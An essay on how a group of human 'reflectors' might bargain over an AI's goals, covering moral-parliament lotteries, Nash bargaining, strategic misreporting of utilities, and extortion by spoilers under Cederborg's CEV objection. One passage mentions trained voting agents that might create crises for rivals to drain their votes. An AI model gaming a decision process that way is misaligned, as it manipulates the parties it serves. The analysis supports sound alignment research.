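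Simulations suggest that these methods satisfy voters less on average than majority methods do. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) compared ten voting methods on more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. On a scale from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for the favourite, satisfaction averaged about 67% under plurality and three other majority methods, 61% under MaxParC, and 57% under both the random ballot and the two methods that require full consensus. Full consensus probably did no better than the random ballot because few of the simulated decisions had an option like m.

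Voters can find broader compromises when they have more options. In one set of the 2010 simulations, with ten voters, the broadest compromise was better than the lottery for 69% of voters when there were three options and for 88% when there were 24. This is a good reason to let reflectors, who have plenty of time, invent more options before they vote.

Heitzig and colleagues recommend these methods for frequent decisions that aren't momentous, where good and bad luck even out. That is a serious objection to using any of them to choose an AI's goals. As the 2020 paper points out, few people would flip a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should be the household's dictator. The reflectors avoid the lottery if they agree on m. But if nobody had thought of m, no option would beat the lottery for all three blocs, and they would face a gamble over the whole future.

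Heitzig and Simmons mention that a group can use the same methods to divide a budget or the seats in a parliament. Reflectors could likewise turn chances into shares of the AI's resources, with 45% going to X's goals, 35% to Y's and 20% to Z's. That removes the gamble if the blocs care mainly about their own shares. But Z cares about wild places wherever they are, so it might care very much about how X's 45% is used.

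### Many small decisions or one large one

Newberry and Ord's main objection to their own proposal is that a parliament can make inconsistent choices from one decision to the next, because it is subject to the same majority cycles as ordinary voting. They regard this as almost unavoidable if the parliament is to prevent theories with tiny credence and enormous stakes from dominating its decisions.

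Separate decisions also miss opportunities to trade. Suppose two blocs of ten reflectors disagree about forests and oceans. The first gains 2 if it gets its way on forests and 1 on oceans, and the reverse is true for the second. With a separate lottery for each question, each bloc expects to gain 1.5. If they settle the questions together, each can give way on the one it cares less about, and both gain 2.

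Putting every decision into one package solves this, but Newberry and Ord think an ordinary person could never work through all the choices of a lifetime that way. They suggest using common sense about when to convene the parliament. Reflectors are better placed because they have centuries and may be making only a single decision, about an AI's goals. Even so, 30 yes-or-no questions make more than a billion possible packages, so the reflectors would have to bargain over parts of the package and then look for trades between the parts.

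Giving some reflectors more weight on the subjects they understand best can also make the group reject a plan that everyone prefers. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a moral theory's weight should depend on the context. Theories that judge acts by their consequences, for example, assume that an agent can tell what its actions will do, which it often can't. Szabo and Modgil show that varying the weights can violate the weak Pareto principle, Arrow's condition about unanimous preferences. Suppose that under a plan, the first bloc gains 3 on forests and loses 2 on oceans, while the second loses 2 on forests and gains 3 on oceans. Both want the plan, because each gains 1 overall. But if the second bloc decides about forests and the first about oceans, they will reject both halves.

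Delegates have nothing to trade when they face only one decision. The 2014 discussion begins with a choice between two options, in which a slightly larger group mildly prefers A and a slightly smaller group thinks A is vastly worse. Bostrom hoped that a small group could win on the issues it cares about most by giving way on others, but here the smaller group has no other issue to give way on. One participant suggested that the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions they will face. Another suggested adding fake motions so that the smaller group would have something to offer. Reflectors can get much the same benefit without fake motions by splitting the AI's goals into several real questions and settling them together.

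Trading can also produce deals that permanently exclude people. Participants in two workshops on the parliamentary model reported that they couldn't stop a coalition from building a new AI that represented only the coalition's own values. X and Y have 16 votes between them, and might use them to exclude Z from all later decisions. The designer could forbid any motion that removes a reflector's seat, but X and Y could get around this by proposing an AI that ignores what Z's members say. The workshop participants tried to write a rule without such loopholes and found it hard.

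### Should the designer lie about the lottery?

In Bostrom's original proposal, the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, and they bargain accordingly, but in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Bostrom wanted the incentives of a lottery without leaving the decision to chance. Newberry and Ord keep this device because under a real lottery an option that almost everybody rejects could win. They admit that members of a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time, but say that for an imaginary one we can stipulate that the delegates don't know.

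Nobody can stipulate that reflectors believe the lottery is real, because they are intelligent and may have read Bostrom's post before the designer fixed them. They could also test it by holding repeated votes. If the leading option had 60% of the ballots in each of ten votes, a real lottery would pick it all ten times only about 0.6% of the time. A participant in the 2014 discussion considered giving delegates amnesia about earlier votes, for a slightly different purpose, but people who forget their past decisions can't learn much from a long reflection.

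In a single vote, the reflectors could ask to run the lottery themselves. Each would seal a number from 1 to 20. They would then open the numbers together, add them up and divide by 20, and the remainder would determine which ballot wins. A designer who refused would reveal the deception. A designer who controlled the simulation could fake the numbers, but would then be falsifying what the reflectors see as well as misinforming them about a rule.

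Suppose X alone works out the truth. It can make the bargaining fail by claiming that m is worth only 0.4 to it, less than the 0.49 it would expect from a real lottery, and refusing every deal. Y and Z still believe in the lottery, so they vote for their favourites, and a wins by 9 votes to 7 and 4. X gets 1 instead of 0.7, so the pretence rewards dishonesty that the lottery was supposed to discourage. With a real lottery, the same lie would have reduced X's expected utility from 0.7 to 0.49.

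The designer could have simple programs bargain for the reflectors and deceive only the programs. This would wrong nobody. The 2014 discussion includes a similar proposal to replace intelligent delegates with a fixed algorithm. But the reflectors would have to tell the programs what they value. If X knew the real rule, it could give its program the false figure of 0.4 and get the same result.

Even if nobody found out, deceiving reflectors would be hard to justify. Unlike the imaginary delegates of a moral theory, reflectors are people or faithful models of people, and they would give up things they care about for votes worth less than they think. For example, Z might make a large concession to X for four of X's votes on another question. Z would believe that its chance of winning there had risen from 20% to 40%, but if the other 12 votes all went to one rival option, its real chance would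 still be zero. This fails the standard for genuine persuasion, since Z would not have accepted the deal if it had known how the designer would count the votes. Asking for consent in advance doesn't help much, because reflectors who agree that the designer may lie to them about the lottery will stop believing in it.

The deception also achieves little. If all 20 vote for m, a lottery and a plurality vote both choose m, so there is no gamble to avoid. The deception changes the outcome only when votes are split, and then it gives the whole decision to the largest group. That may be reasonable for one person who is unsure about ethics and wants to act on the best-supported view. But for reflectors, it removes the protection that minorities thought they were bargaining with. Heitzig and Simmons's ballots avoid the gamble without deception whenever there is full agreement.

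### What working versions show

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes how an AI could simulate a moral parliament to decide how to act, but warns that this wouldn't guarantee good behaviour. Several groups have built or tested parts of the idea, some before the paper was published and some after.

Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents are the closest thing to a parliament without enforceable deals. Besides neglecting compromises, agents that voted strategically could be insensitive to stakes, because an agent facing a minor decision had no reason to spend less of its voting budget than one facing a major decision. Ecoffet and Lehman also had trouble getting the voting to stabilize. They raised, but didn't test, the worry that a theory's agent might create crises for its rivals to make them use up their votes.

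In 2024, the research organization Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, in which delegates for different worldviews divide money among charitable projects. Users choose the delegates and the method for combining their judgments. In one test, the developers used a 2019 survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to model their community. Utilitarians of various kinds held two thirds of the seats. With the same delegates and nine projects, the results changed greatly with the method.

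| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| The worldview with the most delegates decides | Reducing catastrophic risks |
| Highest average score | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A wide spread of projects |
| Each worldview spends its own share, with or without bargaining | The widest spread |

So seating delegates in proportion to credence decides very little until someone chooses a rule. For example, Rethink Priorities considers an extreme minority who think no increase in income could make up for a death. They have very little influence if the group uses the median view, but could have much more under approval voting or a weighted average. However, the tool calculates each delegate's position from scores that the developers or users enter, so it can't show whether delegates would think of a compromise like m.

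Letting delegates talk creates a different problem, because discussion can change their moral judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six language models, both individually and in discussion groups of two or three. The groups were more willing to accept harming someone for a greater total benefit. This happened even when a group's members were identical, so the discussion did more than average their separate opinions. Human groups shift in the same direction, but the study found that the causes were mostly different. A parliament of language models could therefore drift toward one moral theory during bargaining, even if every theory kept its proper number of seats. Sealed statements of the delegates' views from before the bargaining would help a designer detect this drift.

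None of these systems tested whether delegates would keep a deal under a real lottery when they could gain by breaking it. Some evidence on whether people would accept a lottery comes from an online experiment in which Heitzig and colleagues asked participants to choose between MaxParC and plurality for dividing real money. A sizeable fraction preferred MaxParC, but people in the majority strongly preferred majority rule. The best time to adopt a lottery is therefore before the reflectors know which of them will belong to the largest bloc.

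## Bargaining from a disagreement point

Newberry and Ord expected Kira's parliament to settle on the lentil curry, but they had no way to calculate the outcome. Bargaining theory provides a way. The reflectors state their utilities and a formula determines the deal, so nobody can win by being stubborn or haggling well. A bloc may still win by lying about how much it values an option.

A bargaining problem consists of the parties, the agreements open to them (including lotteries), and a disagreement point, which is the outcome that follows if they fail to agree. A party's gain is its utility under an agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement with the largest product of gains, among those that leave nobody below the disagreement point. If the parties have different weights, the weighted Nash solution first raises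 each gain to the power of that party's weight. For the 20 reflectors, the quantity to maximize is

(X's gain)^0.45 × (Y's gain)^0.35 × (Z's gain)^0.20.

Multiplying the bargainers' gains favours balanced deals. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the example of two bargainers who could gain 4 each, or 2 and 6. The gains add up to 8 in both deals, but their products are 16 and 12, so the Nash solution, which maximizes the product, is the even deal.

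Suppose a random ballot decides if the reflectors fail to agree. This random-dictator point is worth 0.49 to X, 0.41 to Y and 0.34 to Z, so m offers them gains of 0.21, 0.29 and 0.16. A lottery that moves a 1% chance from m to a would raise X's gain by 1.4%, but lower Y's by 2.4% and Z's by 3.1%, so the weighted product of the gains would fall by about 0.8%. Moving the same chance to b lowers the product by 1.3%, and moving it to c lowers it by 0.9%. No mixture of these moves raises it either, so the solution is m for certain.

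The answer is the same if the 20 reflectors bargain individually with a weight of 1/20 each, because including X's gain nine times in the product has the same effect as giving the bloc nine times the weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that the formula therefore doesn't depend on how finely one divides the parties.

### Why multiply the gains?

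Nash proved that his original, unweighted rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Measuring a party's utility on a different scale makes no difference.
- No available agreement is a Pareto improvement on the chosen one.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an agreement that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

The weighted version gives up the third condition. There is also some reason to think that patient bargainers would end up near the Nash solution without applying a formula. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of how distant agents might cooperate without communicating, reviews models in which the parties take turns making offers and each round carries a small chance that talks break down. As that chance approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

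The fourth condition is the most controversial. Suppose somebody discovers an option that is very good for Z but that the others would never accept. Z might reasonably feel entitled to more than before, since the best outcome it could hope for has improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, takes such hopes into account. It is meant to give each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could get without pushing anyone below the disagreement point.

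The highest utilities the reflectors' blocs could get are about 0.80 for X, 0.79 for Y and 0.71 for Z. Choosing m gives X 69% of its largest gain, Y 76% and Z only 43%. The group can raise the smallest fraction by giving c about a 9% chance and m the rest. X and Z then each get 55% of their largest gains and Y gets 67%. X's utility falls from 0.70 to 0.66 and Y's falls to 0.67, while Z's rises from 0.50 to 0.54. With more than two parties, making the fractions exactly equal can be wasteful. Here it would lower Y's utility without helping X or Z.

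That seems favorable to Z, but the rule ignores weights except where they affect the disagreement point, so Z's four members count as much as X's nine. The designer could add weights, but the weighted Nash solution already has them and suits a group that has agreed on one share for each original person.

The simplest alternative is a weighted sum, in which the AI multiplies each bloc's utility by its weight and adds the results. The total is 0.66 for m, 0.45 for a, 0.43 for b and about 0.40 for c, so m wins again. But if all of Z's utilities were multiplied by ten, c would win, with 2.20 to m's 1.56. The Nash solution would still be m, because the change would multiply every possible product by the same number. The reflectors therefore don't need a common scale to use the Nash solution.

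A weighted sum can also leave a party worse off than having no deal. In an example of Treutlein's, two parties get 0 each if they don't cooperate. After adjusting their utilities to vary by the same amount, he finds that the outcome with the highest sum is worth −1 to the first party and 3 to the second, so the first would do better to refuse. The Nash solution excludes any deal that leaves a party worse off than no deal.

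Even so, weighted sums of the reflectors' utilities are useful once they have chosen an agreement. If lotteries are available, every Pareto-optimal agreement maximizes some weighted sum. The reflectors could choose the outcome by bargaining and then work out the weights that would make an AI aim for it.

### Which compromise do people think is fair?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared the Nash product and the sum by asking US adults to judge health proposals. Each proposal would affect three equally large groups, for example by making a medical visit cheaper. In one scenario, the first proposal would save one group \$1 per visit and the other two \$101 each, while the second would save all three \$51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has a product 13 times as large. Participants had to pick the "best compromise" from these two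 and a third proposal.

The researchers chose 18 scenarios in which the two methods disagreed and collected 216 answers under each of four conditions. Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw one or two charts. One chart showed each proposal as an area, which made the sum easy to see, and the other showed it as a box whose volume was the product.

| | Chose the Nash product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
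|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |
| With charts (three conditions) | 67% to 76% | 11% to 18% |

A plain dislike of inequality doesn't fully explain these answers. Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality, and participants preferred the Nash product's choice at every penalty size where the two methods disagreed. They also preferred it to maximizing the benefit of the worst-off group.

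This is decent evidence that the Nash solution matches what outsiders call a fair compromise, but the participants had nothing at stake. In the experiment by Heitzig and colleagues, which involved real money, people in the majority wanted majority rule. The health scenarios also had groups of equal size and measured everyone's benefits in the same units. When both methods picked the same proposal, only 42% of participants without charts chose it, so many of them may have struggled with the numbers.

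### Where bargaining should start

The Nash formula is only as fair as the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply it to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, with the theories as the parties. Theories can't literally walk away from a negotiation, so nothing settles what would happen if they did. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates:

- **The worst available outcome:** each party's utility is the lowest that any option would give it.
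- **The random dictator:** each party's utility is what it would expect from a random ballot.
- **An outside default:** this might be doing nothing, or doing whatever would be best apart from morality.

Their example of a good third option shows how the formula works when bargaining starts from the worst outcome, 0 for both parties. The two parties value option A at 1 and 0, option C at 0 and 1, and option B at 0.7 each. The solution is to choose B with certainty whenever the first party's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7.

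Using the random-dictator lottery as the disagreement point makes B harder to reach. A party with 60% of the weight already expects 0.6 from the lottery, so B gives it only 0.1 more, while the other party gains 0.3. The stronger party can therefore hold out for something better, and the solution gives A a 12% chance. B is certain only if the weights lie between about 0.44 and 0.56. Weight counts twice, once in the lottery and again in the bargaining formula. The designer could avoid this by keeping the lottery as it is and giving the blocs equal weights in the formula, but then Z would gain by splitting into two.

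Using the worst available outcome as the disagreement point has a more serious flaw. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah is choosing between grant applications, and the grants have the following values under the two theories he is considering.

| Application | All sentient animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
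| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the theories have equal weight. Without the rat experiment, their worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease gives gains of 5 and 9, the highest product of any option. Adding the rat experiment, which nobody would ever fund, lowers the first theory's worst outcome to −50. The disease project now scores 65 × 9 = 585 and cash scores 60 × 10 = 600, so Abdullah should give cash instead. Reflectors can add options, so a bloc could exploit this by proposing something terrible for its rivals, which is close to threatening them.

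Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option if another option or lottery would be better for one party and no worse for any other. This removes the rat experiment. The random-dictator point also avoids the problem, because no party ranks the experiment first.

An outside default can give more power to a party that likes it. Suppose the AI stays switched off if the parties fail to agree, an outcome worth 0.6 to X but only 0.1 to Y and to Z. X now has little to gain from m. The Nash solution selects option a with 19% probability, which raises X's utility to 0.76 and cuts Y's to 0.57 and Z's to 0.40. X has done nothing wrong, but this looks like domination because X has offered no better argument. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that even a party with 1% of the weight can get its favourite option if failure to agree would be far worse for the others than for it.

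Unlike moral theories, reflectors can fail to agree, and the designer has to decide what happens then. The random ballot seems the best choice among sincere people who don't want to hurt each other. It gives each bloc a fallback based on its agreed weight, and nobody can change that fallback by proposing bad options. The random ballot is much less attractive if one of the 20 would use their ballot to do something terrible.

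Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a different starting point, building on Plant's earlier suggestion in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). They compare bargaining to a market in which each party owns a share of the resources equal to its weight. If the parties reach no deal, each spends its share as it likes.

In one case, Jane wants to give away her savings and is torn equally between a theory on which creating happy people is good and another on which it is gravely wrong. Each theory is treated as a bargainer who controls half the money. Without a deal, the first would spend its half on fertility treatment and the second would spend its half on contraception. The effects would cancel out, and both bargainers would regard the result as no better than doing nothing. Each thinks malaria nets do some good, though less than half as much per dollar as the option it prefers. Since nets are better than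 nothing, they agree to spend all the money on nets.

The same starting point could work for reflectors if the AI's resources are easy to divide. Z would still care how X used its share, but could trade some of its own share for better treatment of wild places. For decisions that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each party a lottery ticket instead, which brings back the random ballot.

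### Bundling decisions

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most damaging objection to the Nash solution is that its answer can depend on how someone divides the decisions. In their example, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give \$1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She gives equal weight to a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one.

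| | Utilitarian | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If she makes the decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, and each theory expects 0. If she makes them together, the solution is to let two die and fund extinction work, which is worth 9 to each theory. The second answer is better, for the same reason that delegates in a moral parliament gain by trading votes. But it is hard to say how many decisions to bundle, because nobody can settle a lifetime's decisions in one package and any smaller bundle looks arbitrary.

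Adding up credence-weighted scores, known as maximizing expected choiceworthiness, avoids this problem when the decisions are independent, because the best total comes from making the best choice in each. This is one reason Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred it to bargaining.

They also had doubts about how the Nash solution handles risk. Suppose James has to divide money between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people in his position want to split the money. If the value of each cause rises at a constant rate with spending, the Nash solution allows a split but ranks it equally with tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to the winner. People who like splitting rarely want to toss the coin. Reflectors would face the same problem with an AI's resources, since the formula treats giving X's goals 45% of everything the same as giving them a 45% chance of everything,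 unless the blocs' utilities distinguish the two.

According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the version of the paper published in 2024 was more favourable to bargaining and found it neither obviously better nor clearly worse than its rival. They defend bargaining further by proposing a rule for how much to bundle: a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny should decide both of her questions at once because she easily can, but she needn't try to decide the rest of her life, which she can't do now. They add that the rival method has its own bundling problem if it first puts the theories on a common scale by looking at the available options.

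How well this rule works depends on how clearly we can say what someone is able to decide, and Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the details open. The rule suits reflectors, who can decide on much larger plans than Jenny can. But whoever divides the AI's goals into parts for discussion could choose divisions that hide good trades. One remedy is to treat every agreement as provisional until the package is complete, so that Z can reopen a settlement about forests when the oceans come up.

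### When X understates the value of m

All these calculations assume that the blocs report their utilities honestly. Critch (2017) warns in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that two parties building an AI together may exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, or how much the AI's decisions affect them.

When bargaining starts from the random-dictator point, X can't easily exaggerate its fallback, because it would have to pretend to like b or c, and the group could then choose one of them. But X can understate m's value. The table shows the solution for several such claims, with each bloc's true utility.

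| X's stated value for m | Solution | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (the truth) | m for certain | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 20% a, 80% m | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 37% a, 6% c, 57% m | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 0.15 | Random ballot | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

When X falsely claims that m is worth 0.45, it appears to prefer the random ballot, which is worth 0.49. The formula therefore gives X some chance of a as compensation, which reduces Y's and Z's gains. Understating m's value further gains X little and risks losing the deal, because if X claims a value below about 0.175, no lottery appears to be better than the ballot for everyone.

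The other blocs can use the same trick. If each bloc claims that m is worth 0.04 less than its fallback, X states 0.45, Y states 0.37 and Z states 0.30. No bloc then appears to want m, so the group falls back on the random ballot, and all three do worse than if they had told the truth.

Limiting the possible agreements would help. X gains by lying because the formula can mix a little of a into the deal. If the group allowed only a single option for certain or the random ballot, claiming 0.45 would lose X the deal and leave it with 0.49. But X could still gain by lying if someone proposed a version of m worth 0.8 to X, 0.6 to Y and 0.45 to Z. Honest reports would still lead to m, but X could get the new version by claiming that m is worth 0.6. Inventing more compromises creates more chances to lie in this way.

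If the reflectors are simulations, the designer could read their utilities from the models instead of asking for them. Values are harder to read than evidence, but the designer may not need much precision. The solution stays at m for certain as long as the figure for X is at least 0.61, so underestimating it by 0.09 doesn't change the outcome. For the same reason, X can't gain from a small lie.

The designer could also explain all four options to a copy of a member of X who hasn't heard how the group will decide, and offer her choices between m and gambles on a and b. She would have no reason to understate the value of m. As with searching their records, the designer should get the reflectors' consent early. If her choices imply 0.7 and the reading of the model gives 0.45, someone should find out why they differ before the group relies on either figure.

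Inspection makes lying harder, but it also gives the designer more power, because whoever reads the utilities could understate X's figure as easily as X could. Each bloc should be able to see how the designer reached the bloc's figure, challenge it, and have an independent reader repeat the measurement.

### Parties who expect different futures

So far, the blocs have disagreed only about what they want. If they also disagree about facts, they can make deals that look like bets. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob's robot has to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

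Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and gives it to Bob if it looks green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 because she thinks red is 90% likely, and Bob expects the same because he thinks green is 90% likely. Both prefer this bet to splitting the cake, and Critch shows that no robot maximizing a weighted sum with fixed weights can do as well for both of them.

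He proved that this holds generally. If the parties have different beliefs, an AI with a Pareto-optimal policy must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to what the AI went on to observe. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's wishes then count nine times as much as Bob's (0.9 to 0.1), so she gets the cake.

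Suppose X is 90% sure that a test plot of cleared forest will recover, and Z is 90% sure that it won't. The AI starts with weights of 0.45 for X and 0.20 for Z. If the plot recovers, X's weight becomes about 20 times Z's. If it doesn't, Z's becomes four times X's. Whichever bloc is right about the trees gains much more say over everything else the AI does, including questions unrelated to trees.

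Both blocs would accept this in advance because each expects to win, but they can't both be right. If the cake is actually equally likely to look red or green, Alice and Bob each get an average of 15 from their bet, less than they would have got by splitting the cake. The bet is better only according to their expectations, so a designer who cares about the actual outcome has less reason to want it than the parties do.

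Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from each other. Reflectors should get as close to this as they can before they bargain, by pooling their evidence and, where possible, planting the test plot and waiting for the outcome. Each disagreement they settle removes a bet. The result matters most for questions nobody can answer until the AI has begun to act. On those questions, the reflectors could let the AI's forecasts follow the evidence while keeping each bloc's say over values fixed. Every bloc would expect to give something up under this arrangement, but none would risk losing its influence over values because its forecast about a forest was wrong.

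## Threats and reflectors who want to harm others

The random ballot is a dangerous fallback if one reflector would use a winning ballot to make the others suffer, or could gain by pretending that she would. A reflector who is pretending can make the same demand as one who means it, but a defence that works against one may fail against the other.

### Bluffs and sincere wishes

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have \$10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her \$500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her \$1,000. If Bob refuses, Alice would only lose money by pressing the button, so her threat works only if he believes she would press it anyway.

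*Extortion and trade negotiations* lists the conditions that make a threat extortion. The threatener does best if the victim gives in, while the victim would rather never have received the threat. Carrying out the threat leaves both of them worse off than if the threatener had never made it. In ordinary bargaining, each side may also threaten to walk away, but walking away leaves the other side no worse off than before.

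A spoiler, who sincerely wants outcomes that are terrible for the others, doesn't fit this description because carrying out the threat doesn't hurt her. She would press Alice's button even if Bob had no money to send, and might think doing so was worth the \$500, so Bob can't count on her backing down if he refuses to pay.

Suppose the nine members of X say they will all vote for a hellish future unless Y and Z accept option a. They would hate that future themselves, so if the others ignore the threat, they have good reason to vote for a anyway. Sealed ballots weaken the threat because X can't prove that it has carried it out. The designer accepted binding ballots so that nobody could break a promise to vote for m, but they also make X's threat more credible, since X could hand in nine ballots marked for hell and offer to withdraw them once the others give in. The designer should therefore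 bind a ballot only as part of a deal that all the blocs involved have signed.

Inspecting X's values would also expose the bluff. But if the rules give sincere wishes more weight than bluffs, a reflector with centuries to spare might train herself to want something terrible. Comparing her with a copy made before the training would show that her values had changed, but not whether she had changed them to gain an advantage.

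In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill are fairly hopeful about trade between people with different values, but they warn that threats could ruin it. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. They add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

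Moorhouse and MacAskill are also worried about threats that people do carry out, because producing something terrible may take far fewer resources than producing something equally good. If a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, using 1% of all resources for harm cancels the value of the other 99%. They aren't sure that all the parties would agree to a law against threats, the obvious solution, or that it would last. They admit that they haven't studied threats closely. There is little public writing on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

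### Cederborg's objection

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg describes what a spoiler could do in a moral parliament where everyone on Earth has a delegate who represents them perfectly. In his example, a few people are fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. They aren't saying this to gain an advantage.

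The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, so the fanatics' votes appear to carry a small chance of the maximum punishment. The fanatics would trade that small chance for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates would rather accept the lesser punishment than risk the maximum one, so nearly everyone votes for it. The lesser punishment can still be horrifying, as long as a clever AI could think of something far worse.

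Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital's page on CEV in 2023. He called it more than sufficient reason not to start bargaining from the random-dictator point. He wrote that anyone who can't reliably notice such a problem isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that this might include him.

His note suggests a simple calculation. Suppose 99 of 100 reflectors value a good future at +1, an empty one at 0 and a hellish one at −100. The remaining reflector is a spoiler who wants the hellish one. If bargaining fails, a random ballot gives the 99 an expected utility of

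0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

An empty future is worth 0 to them, so they would accept one to avoid the ballot. (These utilities don't run from 0 to 1, because it is easier to see what is worse than nothing if an empty future is worth 0.)

The spoiler reaches this tipping point when her share of the ballots is 1 in 101. In general, if hell is k times as bad as the good future is good, the tipping share is 1 in k + 1. Among 20 reflectors, a single spoiler exceeds this share if hell is more than 19 times as bad.

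The others will concede more if the spoiler wants something worse. If she wanted a future worth −20,000, the fallback would be worth about −199 to the 99, and to avoid it they would accept the certainty of the original hell, which would then be Cederborg's "lesser punishment".

The lottery in Bostrom's parliament is only a pretence, so one fanatic in 100 could never win, and the others would be making concessions to avoid a danger that doesn't exist. But as Cederborg points out, giving up the lottery would let any narrow majority do whatever it wanted to everyone else.

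Other compromises from the moral parliament don't solve the problem. If the blocs turn their chances into shares of the AI's resources, the spoiler gets a small hell for certain instead of a small chance of a large one. Under Heitzig and Simmons's consensus ballots, she can force the lottery by refusing to name m. Under MaxParC, the others can still agree on m without her, but her favourite wins if her ballot is drawn. In a group of 20, that leaves a 5% chance of hell even if the other 19 all approve m.

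### What the spoiler would actually get

The calculation shows the worst deal that the 99 would accept, but they might get a better one. Yudkowsky wrote that spoilers could "steal the entire future", and they could if they were able to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The weighted Nash solution, which maximizes the weighted product of the parties' gains, gives the spoilers less.

The result depends on how much the spoiler likes an empty future. Suppose she values hell at 1 and the good future at 0. If the group can choose a lottery between the good future and the empty one, the Nash solution is as follows.

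| Spoiler's utility for an empty future | Chance of an empty future | Average utility of the 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 11% | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 51% | 0.49 |

A spoiler who would be half satisfied with an empty future gets only a 3% chance of one in exchange for giving up her ballot, because even that is worth more to her than her 1% chance of hell. A spoiler who finds an empty future hardly better than a happy one needs a much larger concession. If her utilities exactly mirror everyone else's, she values even a certain empty future at only 1/101, slightly less than her 1% chance of hell, so no deal is possible and the group has to hold the lottery.

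This supports Cederborg's wider complaint that the parliament gives people extra influence for wanting to hurt others, and gives the most to those whose wish is hardest to satisfy. He also describes a man who wants everyone else punished but will settle for a larger say over distant galaxies, and the others have to give him more galaxies the more hateful he is.

In another of his examples, the fanatics divide the heretics by offering to spare those who convert and vote to punish the rest. Each potential convert can escape the maximum punishment only by accepting. The spoiler doesn't need to frighten everyone equally, so a designer can't rely on the 99 to stay united.

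### Replies to Cederborg

One reader of Cederborg's post replied that true fanatics are rare, so their votes would count for little. The reader suspected that people who now advocate eternal torture are confused, and that nobody would still want it after proper reflection. This may be right, and a designer choosing 20 reflectors can look for people with no sign of such wishes. But as the tipping share shows, rarity doesn't help much if the harm is large enough. Cederborg answered that whatever group a designer starts with, the rule will give the largest bonus to whoever in it is most determined to hurt others.

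The same reader thought that engineered minds, unlike evolved ones, might be able to feel roughly as much happiness as suffering. If that makes hell worth −1 instead of −100, the 99 have a fallback of 0.98, and spoilers don't reach the tipping point until they make up half the group. But the reader wasn't very confident of this, and it would be reckless to choose a fallback that is safe only if the reader is right.

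Another reader proposed that people could have all knowledge of themselves deleted from other people's minds, and that nobody would have to exist in an outcome without consenting to it. Cederborg agreed that these rules would prevent some bad outcomes but didn't think they would stop his fanatics, who object to any world that lets heretics go unpunished, whether or not they remember particular heretics. An AI could also hurt people who had left by creating new minds that they would have cared about and making those minds suffer.

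Others doubted that the problem would come up in practice. One argued that powerful countries would never accept such a parliament because they could do better by force. Cederborg agreed that the parliament is probably no longer a realistic option, now that people know about the flaw. Commenting on his later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a reader expected the first advanced AIs to follow instructions instead of acting on everyone's combined wishes. Cederborg replied that people might still use an AI that follows instructions as a step toward building one that acts on everyone's combined wishes.

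### If the fallback is that nothing is done

A designer could drop the random ballot and have the AI do nothing if bargaining fails. If this leads to an empty future, the 99 have a fallback worth 0, and nobody can lower it by threatening hell.

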